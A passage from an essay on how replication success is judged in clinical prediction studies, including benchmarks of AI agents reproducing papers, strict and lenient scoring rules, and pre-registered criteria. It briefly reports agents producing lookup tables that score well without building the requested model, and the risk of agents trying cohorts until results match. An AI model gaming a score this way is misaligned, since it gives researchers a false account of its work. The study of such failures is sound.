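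Differences between cohorts make the failures hard to interpret. The database had grown since the original studies, and the researchers had no access to older versions, so they did not score the numbers of patients. The agents also failed to apply the published entry criteria explicitly, and guessed whom to include from the available data and variable names. They changed some of the statistical methods too, for example by leaving out adjustments for age, sex and education. A wrong percentage could therefore come from the patients, the method or both. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that agents should search for plausible versions of the original cohort and report how they differ. That would help, provided the agents choose the cohort before comparing results, because otherwise they could keep trying cohorts until one gave matching results.

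Newer studies use newer agents and various rules. In *NIBench* (2026), agents test 36 claims from published Alzheimer's studies on raw cohort data and must supply reproducible evidence. Three other studies report results under both a strict and a lenient rule: *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), which covers computational physics; *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), which covers social science; and *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which sets 93 tasks in 12 research areas.

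| Study | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* | 5% of papers exactly reproduced | 91% at least qualitatively correct |
| *Read the Paper, Write the Code* | Over 40% of coefficients and standard errors exact after rounding | Over 80% of values within the 95% confidence interval |
| Wu and colleagues | 14% fully reproduced | Average partial score of 59% |

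The choice of rule changes the headline figure by a factor of two to almost twenty. The 77.4% that Liu and colleagues reported for cancer registry studies, using a 5% tolerance, therefore cannot be compared with any of these figures.

Even a clear rule can reward the wrong thing. *ReproBAIT* (2026) has agents rebuild biological AI tools and expresses each new tool's score as a percentage of the original's. In one case, every attempt produced a lookup table of known structures instead of the type of model the task called for, and a score alone can't reveal this. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) found that agents that handled complex computations well still often misjudged whether a claim had replicated.

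### Fixing the rule before the repeat

Many teams have left open which criterion they would use to judge replication. Cobey, Fehlmann and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines*, found 177 replication studies published in 2018 and 2019. Definitions of success varied between teams, and 54% of the studies succeeded by their own team's definition, but only 46% referred to a registered protocol.

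A team that chooses its criterion after seeing the results can often conclude either that a finding replicated or that it didn't. In the typical SCORE pair, the p-value could be used to argue for replication and the confidence intervals to argue against it. The Parkinson's replication succeeded on three to eight of its eight targets, depending on the criterion.

A team has similar freedom in choosing the tolerance. Suppose two studies measure the same true R² of 0.25, each in a different set of 82 patients. By chance alone, their scores will differ by between 0.10 and 0.20 about 31% of the time. In those cases, a team could declare failure with a tolerance of 0.10 or success with a tolerance of 0.20, and either number would look reasonable. Germani and colleagues' reason for choosing 0.15 depends only on the original scores, so a team could write down a tolerance like this before training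 any models.

A plan should also specify how the team will choose among models, whether it will retrain them, and how it will combine several targets. It should cover what the team will do if it can't rebuild the original cohort, such as which entry criteria it will relax first. The team can't foresee everything, but a plan at least lets readers see which decisions were made later.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, built software for agents that analyse brain scans. The agent's plan must fix the claim and its pass criteria before it computes any results. Five automatic checks follow, including one for replication. The researchers found that language models acting as judges endorsed findings distorted by differences between scanning sites, even when the evidence they were given included the distortion. That is a good reason not to rely on after-the-fact judgement to decide whether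 a result has replicated.

The plan should also allow for an inconclusive result. The correspondence test, one of the 13 measures in SCORE, combines an ordinary test for a difference with an equivalence test. The tolerance for AUC in these examples is 0.05.

| Change in AUC | Standard error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.01 | Equivalent |
| −0.03 | 0.01 | Different, but trivially |
| −0.12 | 0.03 | Different |
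| −0.03 | 0.04 | Indeterminate |

The second and fourth rows have the same change in AUC, but only the study in the second row is precise enough to show that the change is small. Many repeat studies with a few dozen patients would fall in the last row, which describes their results more accurately than "success" or "failure" would.

### Matching the criterion to the claim

The number of criteria should depend on the number of claims in the original paper. Each claim needs one main test.

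| Claim | Test | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The features carry some signal | Permutation test that repeats the whole search | Chance performance in a cohort large enough to detect the signal |
| The score is about this high | Equivalence test, with a tolerance based on how people will use the predictions | A difference clearly above the tolerance, in similar patients |
| The new method is better | Difference between the two models on the same patients | A confidence interval that rules out a worthwhile advantage |
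| Doctors can use this model | Ranking and calibration of the frozen model | Predictions too inaccurate to help with decisions about the intended patients |

Each claim also needs to be judged separately. If a model based on scans beats chance again but no longer beats the clinical model, calling the study "partly replicated" would hide the result that matters most to a hospital deciding whether to pay for scans.

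A small team often can't test every claim. With 80 patients, it can reasonably test for a fairly strong signal, but it should say in advance that it can't determine whether the published score was right.
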